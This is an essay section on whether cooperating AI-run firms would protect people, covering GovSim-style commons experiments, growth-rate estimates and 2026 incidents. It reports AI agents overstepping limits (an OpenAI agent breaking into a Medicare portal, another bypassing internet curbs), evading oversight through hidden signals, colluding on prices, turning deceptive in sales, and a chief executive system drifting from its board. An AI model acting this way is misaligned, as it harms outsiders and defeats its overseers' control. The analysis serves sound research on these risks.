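The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy made a hopeful argument in the 2021 discussion of Critch's post. She took Critch to be arguing that alignment always reduces capability somewhat, so systems that can't cooperate must either sacrifice alignment or go out of business, while systems that can cooperate will make deals to keep it. She saw merit in this but objected that if each AI system does what its owner wants, the owners can ask their systems to invent the methods of cooperation, so people would need to solve alignment first but could leave cooperation to the AI systems.

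Kosoy added that an uncooperative system has a reason to rewrite itself as a cooperative one if it sees even a small chance that others will do the same. Tennenholtz's program, for example, defects against a program that always defects and gets 1, the same as a defector would get, so a system risks almost nothing by switching to it. Against a copy of itself, the program gets 3.

Critch instead pictured a board of directors that at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board drops them. The chief executive may warn that it will now follow the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but the boards don't reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors.

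Another participant asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't each explain the danger to their boards and start negotiating a way out. Christiano thought a chief executive that kept its board content while drifting away from what the directors really wanted was a central example of misalignment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call the failure. But in Critch's scenario the boards choose to give up the meetings, so some of the blame belongs to the competition between their firms.

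With cooperation, a little concern for people can also have a large effect. In the earlier example, each of ten firms gains 9.9 from pollution that causes people a loss of 50. Suppose every firm counts a fraction w of people's losses as its own.

A firm deciding alone would stop only if w were about a fifth, as before.

Ten firms deciding together stop if 500 × w is more than 9, so w must be above 1.8%.

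With an agreement, each firm needs only about a tenth of the concern for people that it would need to stop on its own. The firms could even buy out a rival with no concern at all. If nine of them had a w of 5%, each would pay up to 2.6 to make the tenth firm stop. Together they would pay up to 23.4, and the tenth firm needs only 9.9. Kosoy's argument is strong when the AI systems, or the owners they obey, care about people slightly but not enough to act alone.

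### Agreements that leave people out

If w is zero, the firms gain nothing by agreeing to stop, however well they cooperate. Better cooperation would then protect resources that machines need, but not topsoil.

Cooperation between AI systems could even speed up the damage. Firms that can't agree on who gets a stretch of farmland may fight over it or delay building on it, while firms that agree can start at once. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, three organisations divide the Earth between them, then expand and fortify their sectors as fast as they can in case the others attack later. Their agreement avoids a war, which would also have killed people, but it doesn't slow the building.

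In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), Sourbut, Hammond and Wood mathematically model situations in which several people, the principals, each hand decisions to an AI agent. Things can go wrong because an agent fails to follow its principal's preferences or because the agents fail to work well together. Either failure can come from a difference in preferences or a lack of competence. The paper shows how these factors together determine the principals' welfare. In this model, someone with no agent is not a principal, so agents that scored perfectly on every measure could still leave that person with nothing.

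In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines twenty superintelligent systems with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the systems would naturally cooperate with one another and not with people, who couldn't join the arrangement because they can't reason reliably about the systems' code. For the same reason, he doubts that people could stay safe by playing AI systems off against each other.

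Tennenholtz's work gives this some support. He showed that programs of this kind can sustain roughly any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the table above, a player can always guarantee itself 1 by defecting. People who couldn't defend their farmland could guarantee themselves almost nothing, so an outcome that left them with almost nothing could also be stable.

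Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't follow from people's inability to read code, however. Clients sign contracts they don't understand because they trust a lawyer who does, and an AI system that worked for people could read the other systems' code for them. People would be left out if they had no such system or had nothing to offer the other systems.

### Systems with the same values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thinks the ability to cooperate would decide which groups win. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), he starts with the gains that come with size, such as those from merging two monopolies. For example, suppose one mine supplies one steelmaker, neither has production costs, and customers buy 100 − p tonnes of steel at a price of p.

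When the mine and the steelmaker are separate firms, the mine charges 50 and the steelmaker charges 75. They sell 25 tonnes. The mine earns 1,250 and the steelmaker 625, for a total of 1,875.

One firm: it charges 50, sells 50 tonnes and earns 2,500.

The merged firm earns a third more and sells cheaper steel. Human companies can't keep merging for such gains, because employees hide information, compete for promotion and need supervision, so the cost of coordinating them rises faster than their number. Dai argues that a company staffed by AI systems that all want what the chief executive wants would avoid nearly all of this cost and could grow much bigger. He sees no reason, on efficiency alone, why one AI and its copies shouldn't run the whole economy. A country that put all its productive resources under one such system might then outcompete countries that didn't.

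The economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning because knowledge about local conditions is scattered among many people and a planner can't collect it. Copies of one AI system could weaken this objection by reporting to the centre honestly and quickly. If Dai is right, an economy of many competing AI-run firms might eventually give way to a few giant ones.

Critch saw Dai's argument as part of his own. He thinks human values are hard to express and an aim like maximising power is easy to express, so systems that share the simple aim will work together while the people and institutions around them argue. But the advantage Dai describes goes to any group with a single set of values. Copies of a system that obeyed one person would have it too, even if that person insisted on keeping every field. Groups that have to reconcile many people's wishes, including any democracy, are at a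 disadvantage. This makes it harder to protect everybody, but it doesn't favour careless groups over careful ones.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) describes a further difficulty. Dai expects AI systems to cooperate by merging, with two systems replacing themselves with one that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. If people can switch off or change one of the two, the other has little reason to merge with it, because those people could then switch off or change the new system as well. Systems that accept human correction would therefore lose this way of cooperating and become less competitive. They could still make ordinary contracts, but nobody has measured how much worse contracts would be than merging.

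### The widget makers

Critch also claimed that the parts of each society in charge of production would cooperate with one another so well that they would overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano asked for an example. He asked why, if the United States and China both have productive widget industries, those industries would cooperate with each other better than the countries can.

Christiano considered whether widget makers would share their technical discoveries. American firms that gave theirs to Chinese firms would do worse than American firms that charged for them, so competition would eliminate those that gave discoveries away. Charging would also benefit the United States. The firms in the production web compete for profit, so he saw no reason for them to have the advantage that Dai attributes to systems with the same values. Monopolies in the web, for instance, would charge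 one another whatever price was most profitable.

Critch answered, correctly, that companies with faster and more creative negotiators could certainly agree on lower prices when both gained. In the steel example, the mine could sell its ore at cost in return for a fee of 1,500. The mine would then earn 250 more than before, and the steelmaker would earn 375 more. The two firms would get the whole benefit of a merger without sharing any values.

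But governments could hire equally good negotiators, so the answer doesn't explain why the industries would do better than the countries. Critch added that the parts of a company best at bargaining would have been selected for speed and simplicity, and would care less about human survival than the company as a whole. He said they would gradually take over the company through moves that each looked good for it. Christiano had asked him for an example of this process, but Critch only described it again.

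Elsewhere in the discussion, Critch gave a better reason: bargaining tends to succeed on simple objectives like production and fail on complicated ones like safeguarding human values. A sale of widgets needs only two parties to agree on a price, and both benefit immediately. A treaty to protect farmland needs nearly every country to sign, a definition of farmland, and inspectors, and countries that refuse to sign benefit anyway. Trade could therefore advance faster than treaties even if widget makers were no better at cooperating than governments.

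This narrower claim is enough to explain how a production web might grow faster than the rules for it. It doesn't answer Christiano's other question of why the firms' owners would let profits keep going into more production when their own food was running out.

### How capable bargainers can still fail

The hopeful argument also depends on AI systems reaching agreements whenever all of them stand to gain. A participant in the 2021 discussion imagined two systems that each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Each is trained to play the best reply to whatever the other does, and the only stable outcome is a ruthless contest that makes the Earth uninhabitable and kills everyone, even though both systems are nearly aligned. The participant also gave reasons to doubt this scenario. A system that planned by predicting what people would approve of wouldn't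 behave this way, and systems that were bad at bargaining would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

Even good bargainers can fail to reach a deal because of what they don't know about each other. Suppose a mine releases acid into a river, which costs a power company downstream 11. Stopping would cost the mine either 2 or 10, with equal probability, and only the mine knows which. The power company can make one offer.

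Offer 10: the mine always accepts, and the power company gains 1.

Offer 2: the mine accepts half the time, and the power company gains 9 × ½ = 4.5 on average.

The power company offers 2. Half the time the mine refuses and the acid keeps flowing, although stopping it would have cost 1 less than the damage. Better reasoning wouldn't help the power company, because 2 is already its best offer. If mines could prove their costs by opening their accounts, a mine with a cost of 10 would do so, and the power company could then assume that any mine that kept its accounts closed had the lower cost. AI systems that could inspect one another might therefore solve much of this problem, unless inspection also revealed secrets that a rival could use.

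Unbreakable promises create a different problem. Suppose two firms have to divide a site worth 100 and get nothing unless they agree. If one binds itself to accept no less than 70, the other does best to take 30. Each firm therefore wants to bind itself before it has read the other's promise. If both demand 70, the demands add up to 140, neither firm can back down, and both get nothing. A human negotiator can usually find an excuse to back down, but an unbreakable promise is valuable to an AI system because it rules that out.

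Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, opens a set of lecture slides with a cartoon of two self-driving cars. The first asks the second whether its passenger would take the wheel and pull over if the first tailgated it. The second car won't say, so the first takes that as a yes and demands that it move aside. The second calls this a bluff, and the first asks if it wants to take that chance. Conitzer's point is that systems can be intelligent and aligned with human values and still end up in tragedies of this kind.

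The likelihood of such a failure depends partly on how much control people give AI systems. A participant in the 2021 discussion described a flash war in which military AI systems persuade their governments, in good faith, to let them make hair-trigger threats, which are then carried out. Shulman found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems so poor at predicting disaster, since AI systems that powerful should be able to forecast the risk and report it. The participant replied that leaders might see the systems outperform people in many other fields and assume they were good at forecasting too.

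Failures like these would harm people most when they affect something that both people and machines need. For example, the collapse of an agreement to limit acid gas would hurt both. Firms would not have agreed to protect something that only people need, so there would be no agreement to collapse.

### How people could become a party to the agreement

People could bargain with the firms if they owned things the firms wanted. If Christiano is right that people's needs are cheap to meet, even a small income from shares or land might pay for them. A commenter on *ai rights for human safety* doubts that trade could support people. If AI systems do every job better and also cost less to keep alive, the commenter expects people to survive only through benevolence, though growth into space might make room and goods cheap enough to change that. But the commenter is mainly concerned with wages, and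 people who own land could bargain without a job as long as the firms respected their property rights.

People could also use the threat of force to be included in the firms' bargaining. In the ten-firm example, if people could credibly threaten to make each firm lose more than 9, the firms would be better off agreeing to stop polluting. The threat would be less believable if carrying it out also cut off people's own food or power, as it would in the production web. Cooperation among the firms weakens the threat further, because ten firms that defend one another are much harder to hurt than one.

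If AI-run firms needed law among themselves, people could rely on the same enforcer. The economist Robin Hanson compares living among much more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country, where a retiree with few skills to sell mainly wants the locals to respect property. He argues that people could prosper if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law that they used among themselves. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that systems able to merge would have no use for law among themselves, so only people would need it. Firms that couldn't read one another well enough to merge would still want courts, and people would be safe if those courts also heard their claims and could enforce the judgments.

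Finally, people could have AI systems that bargained for them. This would answer Yudkowsky's objection about code, but it depends on alignment. Kosoy notes that a system serving many people at once takes extra research because someone has to decide how to balance their goals. Even an excellent negotiator also can't get much for a client who has nothing to offer and no way to cause trouble.

Representatives would therefore achieve the most while people still own much of the economy and the firms still need them as workers and customers. Programs like Tennenholtz's keep to their terms even after the balance of power changes. An early agreement could therefore keep protecting farmland after people had nothing left to trade for it, as long as the firms couldn't rewrite their programs and every new firm had to accept the same terms.

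## What AI agents do with shared resources in experiments

Arguments about how well AI systems could cooperate usually assume that the systems calculate without error. Researchers have also tested how real language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, manage a shared resource. Each copy of a model, called an agent, plays a fisher, a factory owner or a household. It reads a description of the situation and replies with a decision, and the researchers record whether the resource lasts.

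### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known of these experiments. Five agents, all copies of one model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and discuss them in ordinary language, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses. A group succeeds if the fish last twelve months.

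With a full lake, the group can safely catch 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Catching a little more empties the lake quickly. Suppose every agent wants 12:

Month 1: 100 − 60 = 40, which doubles to 80

Month 2: 80 − 60 = 20, which doubles to 40

Month 3: the agents want 60, take the last 40, and the lake is empty

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings with the same arithmetic: the lake, a pasture, and a river that factories pollute. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo at 40%, Qwen-110B at 20% and GPT-4 at 6.7%. The other eight models in the main results never succeeded, and the smallest ones used up the resource in the first month.

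These failures came more from bad forecasting than from greed. When the models chose a catch with no other agents involved, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that were better at predicting what the others would take made the stock last longer. The resource lasted four months longer on average when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than the safe amount. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22% compared with those that could.

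The researchers let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. This lowered the success rate from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Newer models and scarcer resources

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round and can save any surplus. An agent that runs short and has no savings leaves the game for good. Some groups could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could cap catches, punish overfishing, share out savings or expel a member.

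The table gives results from 40 runs in each condition. The group needs 35 units per round in total.

| Sustainable catch by the end of the game | Lasted 12 rounds, no laws | Lasted 12 rounds, with laws | Lasted and nobody starved, no laws | Lasted and nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.5% | 85% | 52.5% | 75% |
| 32.5 | 20% | 22.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 28 | 20% | 25% | 0% | 2.5% |

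The 72.5% is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3%, because the rules differ and the earlier figure includes the pasture and the river, where the models did worse. Laws seem to have helped when fish were plentiful, although the gain is not statistically significant after Rehm's correction for six comparisons. They made almost no difference when fish were scarce. In the middle row, the lake began full and a group that saved early could have fed everyone to the end, but this happened in only one run in twenty.

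In the poorest lake, each of two changes raised the share of groups in which nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5%. One gave the group a shared reserve of 100 units, which it could distribute only by passing a law. The other let the models reason at length before proposing laws and making decisions. Ten of the eleven successful groups with the reserve kept all five members, while all eleven with extra reasoning had expelled somebody.

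*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which AI agents begin to overuse a shared resource. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) act as households with solar panels, and together they need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared energy store. The store renews itself, like a fish stock. The agents can't talk to each other or see what the others do. They are told to keep their own power on and warned that heavy use can shrink the store for everybody.

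All three models preserved the store as long as its peak renewal was at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round. When the researchers lowered the peak to 10, all three drew the store down too far. At about 9.2, the agents effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and more than 90% of the shortfall came in the second half of the game. A growing economy of AI-run firms would eventually pass the same threshold for any resource that renews at a fixed rate.

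The households could have avoided this by switching off some appliances. The researchers calculated that purely selfish households would preserve the store if they valued power in the next round at 95% of power now, but would drain it if they valued it at 90%. So selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion, and the models behaved more like impatient planners. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the problem for Gemini but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

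Many of the models in the 2026 studies are small, cheap versions, far less capable than the managers in Critch's stories would be. Forecasting failures may disappear as models improve, but failures caused by the players' incentives are less likely to.

### Group size, copying and shared rules

A production web would contain many more than five firms. To make larger groups practical, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked each model for a strategy only once, first in words and then as a computer program. They requested some strategies that favoured the group and others that favoured the individual player, then had the programs play one another in groups of up to 256.

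They also simulated 512 users who each ran one AI assistant and tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In the shared-resource game, groups of 4 ended up with 91% of the possible welfare and groups of 64 with 15%, on a scale where 0% is the worst total the players could reach and 100% is the best. Group-minded assistants made up 56% of the population when groups had 4 members and 19% when they had 64.

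Willis and colleagues think small groups do better because some of them, by chance, have no selfish members. These groups earn a lot, so other users copy them. If half the assistants are group-minded, about one in 16 groups of four will have no selfish member, compared with fewer than one in a billion billion groups of 64. The researchers present these results as a guide to where copying leads, not a forecast of how quickly it gets there.

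Group size can matter even without copying. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), players learn by trial and error to pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. Groups of two to four did well, while groups of five to seven stripped the trees. Each player bears a smaller share of the damage in a larger group, as with Hardin's herders.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of copying and shared rules. Its agents lived off a renewable stock for up to 50 rounds, and a run ended early if the stock collapsed or anyone starved. Agents with neither influence lasted 16 rounds on average, and those that could see and imitate high earners lasted 18. Agents that voted each round on a common rule but couldn't imitate lasted 27, or 38 if they started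 with selfish instructions. Adding imitation to the vote sometimes made selfish groups do worse, because agents copied short-term winners. This is a problem for the production web, where firms constantly copy profitable rivals and don't vote on common rules.

Attitudes between the agents also had an effect. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told GovSim agents how they regarded, trusted or influenced one another. In groups of three, friendly agents scored clearly better than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with no instructions about relations, a friendly description helped Llama 3.3 in several larger groups, hardly changed GPT-4.1's results, and had mixed effects on the other two models. However, when agents debated questions with right and wrong answers, friendly teams were usually less accurate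 than teams with no such instructions.

Information about a shared resource can help even openly hostile rivals conserve it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents build industry and armies, attack one another, and all lose if they use up a shared biosphere. Agents that could see their neighbours' situation attacked more but preserved more of the biosphere. Agents that knew how much of the biosphere remained used it up more slowly and lied less.

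### Damage to people outside the game

In nearly all of these games, the players who destroy the resource are the ones who suffer. Even in GovSim's river scenario, where each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of the water, the factories have to stop when the clean water runs out. This matches Case A in the earlier example of ten firms, where the firms themselves gain from an agreement to stop. The experiments are therefore evidence about resources that AI-run firms need, such as cooling water, but poor evidence about resources they don't need, such as topsoil. A group that never exhausts the resource in GovSim might still poison a river that only a village drinks from.

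None of these games includes such a village, though adding one to GovSim would be fairly simple. The villagers would drink from the river, buy nothing from the factories and take no part in the monthly discussion. Researchers could then vary how much production the factories had to give up to keep the water drinkable, and see at what point the agents running them stopped protecting it.

A few experiments partly resemble competition between AI-run firms. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), two groups draw on one pool of resources, so each can leave the other with too little. But if either group gets too little, the whole system fails, so a group that deprives the other also harms itself.

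*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports on games in which agents see environmental outcomes that never affect their earnings. The researchers gave the agents 24 profiles with different priorities, including concern for the environment. The agents' choices broadly matched their profiles, with exceptions that depended on the model and the game. Standard tests of the models' values did not consistently predict their choices. Owners who wanted an AI manager to spare farmland would therefore learn more from its decisions than from its answers about farmland.

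The votes on expelling a member in Rehm's experiment are closer to a test of harm to others, because the expelled agent loses everything and the rest gain. Seven of the eight models favoured themselves over their peers. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they would expel another agent and 3% of the time when they would expel itself. Rehm also held repeated votes on one expulsion law, varying only when it would take effect. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be expelled at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion waited for a future crisis. Giving voters the full text of the law did not eliminate the difference. Depleting farmland also causes harm later and to no particular person, so the reluctance that protected a named agent might do little to protect people in general.

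Price-fixing is cooperation that harms outsiders. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Fish and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model agents set collusive prices or divided a market among themselves without being told to. Simpler pricing programs had already raised the same concern.

Suppose two firms make a product for 2 each, and customers buy 10 − p units at a price of p.

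If the firms compete, the price falls to 2, customers buy 8 units, and the firms make no profit.

If the firms settle on a price of 6, customers buy 4 units, and the firms make 4 × (6 − 2) = 16.

The customers lose 24. They pay 16 more for the 4 units they still buy and lose 8 in value from the 4 they give up. The firms have cooperated perfectly, but the firms and customers together are 8 worse off. Similarly, in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou found that models trained to win sales also became more deceptive towards the people they were selling to.

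Victims of a cartel can buy less or look for another seller, but villagers beside a poisoned river may not buy anything from the firms that polluted it. Both groups need a regulator who can see what the firms are doing. Reid and colleagues warn that agents might evade monitoring by hiding signals to one another in ordinary-looking messages.

Automated systems have also harmed outsiders in the real world. Willis and colleagues mention programs that collect training data for language models from small code-hosting websites. The programs sent so many requests that some of the sites went down, although nobody intended this.

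## How fast the damage could grow and how fast people respond

A regulator who can see what AI-run firms are doing must still act before the damage becomes fatal, and the time available depends on how fast the firms grow. Growth is usually measured by doubling time, the time a quantity such as industrial output takes to double. Ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold. Today's physical output takes a few decades to double, which gives governments time to notice a problem, argue about it and pass a law.

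### How fast robots could build more robots

A shortage of workers limits industry today. A company that doubled its machines would have nobody to run half of them, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this limit would disappear with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Such AI could control robots, so factories could make robot workers as well as goods.

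Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast US industries could grow if they reinvested everything they produced. He used government tables that record how much each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore, electricity and machining needed to smelt aluminium, along with data on how much equipment each industry holds. By his calculation, output would double roughly once a year with 2017 production methods and no new inventions.

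The technical posts behind the essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), add one obstacle to growth at a time. The table converts their growth rates into doubling times for factories that run around the clock except for maintenance and cooling.

| Obstacle added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computer chips cost money | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.0 years |
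| New buildings and equipment take months to come into use | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* later estimates that, before accounting for consumption, doubling could take only four to eight months if firms adapted their methods to robots.

The economy couldn't reach this pace immediately, because it now makes a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder expects electricity output to take about four years to double after full automation, then two more years to double again. If firms built solar panels on the world's cropland first and nobody stopped them, the panels would cover all of it when electricity output reached about 44 times today's level, or 5.5 doublings.

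First doubling: 4 years

Second doubling: 2 years

Remaining 3.5 doublings, at one to two years each: 3.5 to 7 years

Total: 9.5 to 13 years

The longer figure fits better because Binder estimates a doubling time closer to two years for an economy that runs on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect growth to speed up over time and describe three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, for instance through phones with cameras, which might raise physical output tenfold before it hits the limits of what people can do. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, very small machines build almost anything.

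Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling of the robot stock would take. The first starts from US manufacturing, which adds about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and machinery. At that rate it takes about two years to produce as much value as the buildings and machinery are worth, and better management by AI could shorten that. The second starts from a $100,000 robot, which could earn $240,000 a year by working day and night and so pay for itself in five months, although the cost of building new factories would lengthen this considerably. Davidson and Hadshar settle on about a year, though they write "a few years" in an appendix. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

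Costs usually fall as production grows. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled, and that doublings might eventually take days or weeks. Their evidence that doublings could become this fast is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This evidence is weak because these animals can't build industrial plants such as steelworks, and Davidson has accepted that they may be too limited to rebuild an economy.

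Critch's fictional factories, whose number grows sixfold a day, double much faster.

Doubling time: 24 hours ÷ log₂(6) ≈ 9 hours

This is over 900 times as fast as doubling once a year. Davidson and Hadshar get doubling times of a few hours when they assume that costs keep falling until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but they consider days or weeks a more reasonable limit.

### Mines, power stations and permits

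In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one critic pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it. A solar-powered factory could therefore hardly copy itself in less than a year. Another participant replied that this holds for today's panels but not for every possible technology, since duckweed, a small water plant, doubles within days on sunlight alone. Another critic objected that robots would make labour cheap but not land, energy or raw materials, whose prices would soar. Davidson conceded that the estimate assumes firms reinvest everything. If they reinvested 20%, as the economy does now, each doubling would take five times as long.

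The website Counting Atoms compares building AI infrastructure with the Manhattan Project, which took three years with wartime urgency and no permits to wait for. It concludes that most bottlenecks would take at least three to five years to clear even with that kind of effort. It also lists waiting times of 128 to 144 weeks for large power transformers and order backlogs until 2029 at the three companies that make big gas turbines.

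These delays matter most at the start. Firms can double the number of mines every year even if each takes three years to build, as long as they start enough to multiply the total eightfold every three years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that an average delay of two years per building would lengthen the doubling time from about 10 months to 17.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all the output, since people want only so many cars. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than 10 times today's physical output, so human demand alone could support three or four doublings. Beyond that, industry needs another reason to grow. Another reader suggested arms races between owners, and compared a closed loop to automated factories on an alien planet, which could keep doubling whether or not the local animals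 wanted the products. The later doublings therefore depend much more on link 1 of the scenario than the early ones do.

Permits are the limit that people control most directly. Binder expects regulation to slow growth without stopping it, for the same reason that countries loosen their rules in version 1c of Critch's story. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analysis showed that such growth was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That criticism is fair, because the calculations describe an economy that reinvests heavily and meets little opposition. A doubling time of one or two years is therefore closer to the fastest growth that known technology allows than to a forecast.

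### How much warning people would get

If the damage grows in step with industry and people notice it at 10% of the lethal level, it still has to grow tenfold before it kills everyone.

Doublings left: log₂(100% ÷ 10%) ≈ 3.3

Warning time: 3.3 × the doubling time

People have about three years and four months to respond if the doubling time is one year, and a little over three months if it is one month. With Critch's factories, they would have 31 hours.

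If growth speeds up so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, and the first takes a year, people who detect the damage at 10% of the lethal level have only about 2.6 years before it becomes lethal. Detecting it at 1% leaves 6.6 doublings instead of 3.3. At a steady growth rate, the extra warning is over three years if each doubling takes a year, but only about three months if each takes a month.

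Stopping growth in output may not be enough, because if a poison never breaks down, the total in the environment keeps rising even when factories hold their output steady. If governments freeze output when the total reaches half the lethal amount, the other half arrives after 1.44 doubling times, which is about 17 months if output had been doubling every year. To be safe, governments have to end the releases altogether.

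Environmental damage can also appear late. A chemical might take a year to seep from the soil into wells, so the poison people find in their water today was released a year ago. If the factories have doubled since then, twice as much is already seeping toward the wells.

Warning time with a lag: (3.3 × the doubling time) − the lag

The table shows the warning time from the moment people notice 10% of the lethal damage until industry has released a lethal amount.

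| Doubling time | No lag | One-year lag | Five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 5.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | Too late by 1.7 years |
| 4 months | 13 months | 1 month | Too late by 3.9 years |
| 1 month | 3.3 months | Too late by 9 months | Too late by 4.7 years |

"Too late" means that industry has already released a lethal amount of poison by the time anybody notices the harm. People could then survive only by removing the poison or sheltering from it.

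The calculation is least worrying for farmland. Covering a field with solar panels does immediate, visible damage, so farmers and food buyers would have noticed by the time panels covered 10% of the world's cropland. A long-lasting poison with a delayed effect is much more worrying, and people might not know which substance to look for.

### What responding took in 2026

People have to detect the harm, find out who caused it, agree on a rule and enforce it, which can take years even when each step goes reasonably well. Governments took 13 years to get from the first scientific warning about the ozone layer to the treaty that protects it. An industry that doubled every year would grow about 8,000-fold in that time.

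A much smaller case from Australia shows how response time is spent when an AI system causes the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian public health data broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it sent instructions through the public reporting page, got the server to carry them out, and opened non-public files. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, reports that OpenAI's review found no access to patient records.

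OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach until August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to an inbox that staff checked once a day, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relayed Guardian Australia's reporting. Nine days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister without mentioning the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company's response hadn't been good enough. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages showed delays in Canberra as well.

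The legal response took longer. The agent had broken no existing Australian law, and police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a new regulator, compulsory reporting of incidents within a set time and a possible offence of failing to prevent AI systems from causing harm. It planned to introduce the legislation to parliament in 2027.

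The next table shows how much an industry would have grown since 18 June, the date Antena 3 gives for the break-in.

| Stage | Days after the break-in | Growth, doubling yearly | Growth, doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices | At least 44 | At least 9% | At least 2.7-fold |
| The government learns of it | 84 | 17% | 6.8-fold |
| Earliest date for a bill | 197 | 45% | 89-fold |

With monthly doubling, damage at 10% of the lethal level on the day of the break-in would have reached 68% by the time the government heard about the break-in. With yearly doubling, it would have reached only 12%, and the bill would still have come in time.

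The comparison is rough. The prime minister described the hack as minor, and officials would presumably respond faster if people were dying. But the hack was unusually easy to attribute, because OpenAI had a record of what its agent had done and reported it voluntarily. A polluting firm would have reason to keep quiet.

Companies that wanted to slow down acted much faster than legislators. Within about a week after July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face ended, OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

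On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and within five days it announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

These pauses show that a company can stop something within days when a single management controls it and it is clearly the source of the misbehaviour. Neither condition would hold for pollution from hundreds of firms. The paused models were also still in training, so few people depended on them for food or electricity, whereas shutting down the production web would cut off both.

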